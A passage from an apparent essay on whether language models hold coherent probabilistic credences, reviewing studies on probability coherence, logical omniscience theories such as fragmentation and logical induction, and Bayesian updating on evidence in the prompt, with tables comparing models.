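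Hofweber and colleagues hold that only models trained towards truth must have coherent credences. A base model is trained to predict texts that contradict one another, whereas people learn from a world that contains no contradictions. Still, conflicting texts don't justify incoherent credences about the world, because a reader can divide her confidence between the versions.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested coherence without giving models any evidence in the prompt. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. These events were still in the future, so the training data didn't settle them. The researchers combined the answers into expressions that equal zero for any coherent agent, such as

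P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

None of the models was perfectly coherent, though the larger ones came closer. As in people's judgements, the totals were further from zero when an expression had more added terms than subtracted ones. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that models, like people, may pull their estimates towards 0.5. Suppose a model's underlying credences in the three claims are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7, which are coherent, but it reports 0.8 times each credence plus 0.1. Its reports are then 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66, so the expression equals 0.10 instead of 0.

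Reports of this kind would still add up to 1 for a claim and its negation, so a researcher who checked only this sum would miss the problem. The same pull would turn a credence of 1 in a settled claim into a report of 0.9. However, Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that random noise in the estimates could also explain the overall pattern.

The strongest models now pass some simple tests. A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, and *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never broke this rule in English. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%.

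Other tests still reveal incoherence. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), models judged in separate questions whether each of three labels applied. Exactly one did, so the three probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.14 for a system called Jev and 0.71 for Qwen3.8-27B. Even after rescaling to add up to 1, the probabilities differed from those the same systems gave when they chose among the three labels in one question, by 0.096 for Jev and 0.085 for Qwen. This supports the objection that different prompts can draw on different information.

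*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes limits on Dutch books as a training objective. A model that fully met this objective would be coherent, but it could still be wrong. For example, it might give the wrong date, 5 June, a credence of 0.97 and spread the rest evenly over the other dates. No bookmaker could guarantee a profit by betting against it at those odds.

### Seeing every consequence

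The betting argument also supports the requirement that an ideal agent be certain of every logical truth. An agent with a credence of 0.9 in a theorem would sell, for 0.90, a bet that is certain to return 1. But a bookmaker can be sure of this profit only if he knows the theorem is true. It seems too strict to call an agent irrational for missing a proof that nobody has found, and philosophers have proposed several weaker requirements.

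In 1967 Ian Hacking suggested that a claim remains possible for a person until they know it is false, even if logic rules it out. Someone can know two premises without having drawn the conclusion. A model could therefore know that a woman was born on the day a bridge opened, and know when the bridge opened, but be unsure of her birthday. Hacking's proposal allows for this gap but doesn't help predict which conclusions a model will miss.

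Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal was also a reply to Glymour. His agent has perfect command of the logic of "and", "or" and "not", but can be unsure whether a theory implies a piece of evidence. On this view, physicists already knew about the shift in Mercury's orbit, and they became more confident in relativity because they discovered that it implied the shift.

A model can learn implications in a similar way, for instance from text stating that a theorem follows from certain axioms. But models can fail to follow even Garber's simpler logic. Hase and colleagues taught their model a sentence about where Grace Stone Coates had studied, but it did not accept that sentence with the words "is true" added.

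Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, lets an agent improve its mathematical credences over time. An algorithm assigns each mathematical claim a price, which represents its credence, and revises the prices as it computes more. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if a digit of pi is too far along to compute, 0.10 is a sensible price for a bet that pays 1 if the digit is 7.

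A model that reasons before answering resembles a logical induction algorithm, because its answers can improve without new evidence. But logical induction guarantees good probabilities only in the long run, whereas a model usually stops after a limited amount of reasoning. The reasoning also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the model has to start again in a new conversation.

Another approach divides the mind into fragments. David Lewis once believed that a street ran roughly east to west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He could hold all three beliefs because he never used them together. Robert Stalnaker also defends the idea that separate bodies of information can guide different parts of a person's behaviour. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo develop this idea by listing the information available to a person for each task. For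 example, someone who can't name an English word ending in "mt" may recognise at once that "dreamt" is one.

Fragmentation fits language models better than the other proposals, because what a model can recall depends on the task. It may give 12 March a probability of 90% when completing the obituary and 3% when answering a question, or recall a fact in only one direction. However, a list with a separate entry for every prompt would fit any behaviour. The theory would need general rules about when information is available to make predictions, such as that a model recalls a fact more easily in the order its training data stated it.

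Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, considers fragmentation promising but too crude. In his example, a weak chess player makes a move that allows checkmate. The player knows every move that leads to the checkmate and would learn no new facts from an explanation. Existing theories of fragments don't explain why people in this position can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight. Schwarz thinks the general problem is retrieval. The information may be in the wrong form for the task, or in a poorly indexed part of memory.

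His description also fits the models that could recite a biography but couldn't name the person's employer when asked. Standard Bayesian theory assumes that an agent can use all its information at once, so it can't distinguish this failure from ignorance.

### Evidence in the prompt

A model can fail to retain most of its training documents and still respond well to a document in its prompt, so the two abilities need separate tests. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested how models respond to evidence in the prompt by giving them questions with different kinds of evidence and asking for an answer and a confidence level. The table shows results for science questions.

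| Evidence in the prompt | GPT-3.5: confidence | GPT-3.5: accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 67.0% | 0.925 | 73.0% |
| Supports the right answer | 0.943 | 84.1% | 0.986 | 91.5% |
| Irrelevant | 0.714 | 53.0% | 0.861 | 70.0% |
| Conflicts with the right answer | 0.827 | 57.2% | 0.875 | 67.5% |
| Supporting evidence plus contradictions | 0.945 | 84.7% | 0.977 | 90.5% |

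Supporting evidence raised the models' confidence, as it should. Irrelevant evidence lowered their confidence, but would leave an ideal agent's credence unchanged. Adding contradictions to the supporting evidence made almost no difference, perhaps because the models had already learned many of the answers and could ignore the false sentences.

These comparisons are hard to interpret because the models could change their answers as well as their confidence. In one of the researchers' examples, a model is asked which part of a cell produces energy. When given good evidence, it answers "mitochondria" with a confidence of 0.9. When given an irrelevant passage about a flat tyre, it answers "tire" with a confidence of 0.1. The two numbers are about different claims, so the difference doesn't show that the model became less confident in either. Both models in the table are also old.

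Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, avoided this problem by fixing the claims in advance. They compared pairs of possible continuations, such as "My favourite author is William Shakespeare" and the same sentence with Jane Austen. Then they added a remark, for instance that the speaker prefers reading social observers. By Bayes' theorem, the remark should change the log odds between the two authors by

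expected change = ln(P(remark given Austen) / P(remark given Shakespeare))

Every probability in this calculation came from the model itself, so the test measures whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected changes and the model's actual changes. Across 6,460 comparisons, it ranged from 0.477 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.743 for a Qwen2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters.

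Larger models generally had higher coefficients, but a correlation doesn't measure the size of the changes. A model whose changes were always a tenth of the right size would still have a coefficient of 1. All the models updated too little. For the Qwen model, the slope between the expected and actual changes was 0.482. If evidence should raise a probability from 50% to 80%, a model with that slope would raise it only to about 66%. The Qwen model also updated in the right direction only 75.8% of the time.

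The study covers only base models, and its probabilities concern what an imagined speaker will say. A model could predict such remarks coherently and still have incoherent credences about facts.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent assistants on problems much like judging a newspaper from its record. A model might read how often a source had been right before, and then answer separate questions about whether the source was careful and whether its new claim was true. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 that the source is careful. It also gives the claim 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The probability of the claim should then be

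0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

If the model gives 0.85 when asked about the claim directly, its answers are incoherent. Potash measures the gap in log odds, and here it is 0.47. Near a probability of 50%, a log-odds gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, which answers part of the objection about separate prompts. If the gap varies around zero as the wording changes, the model's answers are unstable, and averaging them would reduce the gap. A gap that remains under all three wordings is better evidence of incoherent judgement. The table gives the average gap and an estimate of the persistent part, with its 95% interval. The two columns use different kinds of average, so each is best compared across models rather than with the other column.

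| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

The first two models' direct answers were within two percentage points, on average, of what their other answers implied. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from changes in wording, while much of Gemini's persisted across wordings. Models that reasoned longer were not generally more coherent. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used nearly 17,000.

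Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). A user could therefore treat a large gap as a warning without knowing the right answer. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because two numbers far apart can't both be close to the truth.

All the models were nearly coherent when the prompt stated every probability in a simple artificial problem. Most of the larger gaps appeared when the models had to interpret phrases such as "most sources are careful" or combine several claims. Potash replaced the real names in the factual claims with invented ones so that the models couldn't answer from memory. A model could therefore do very well on this test and still assign a probability of only 3% to the birthday from the obituary.
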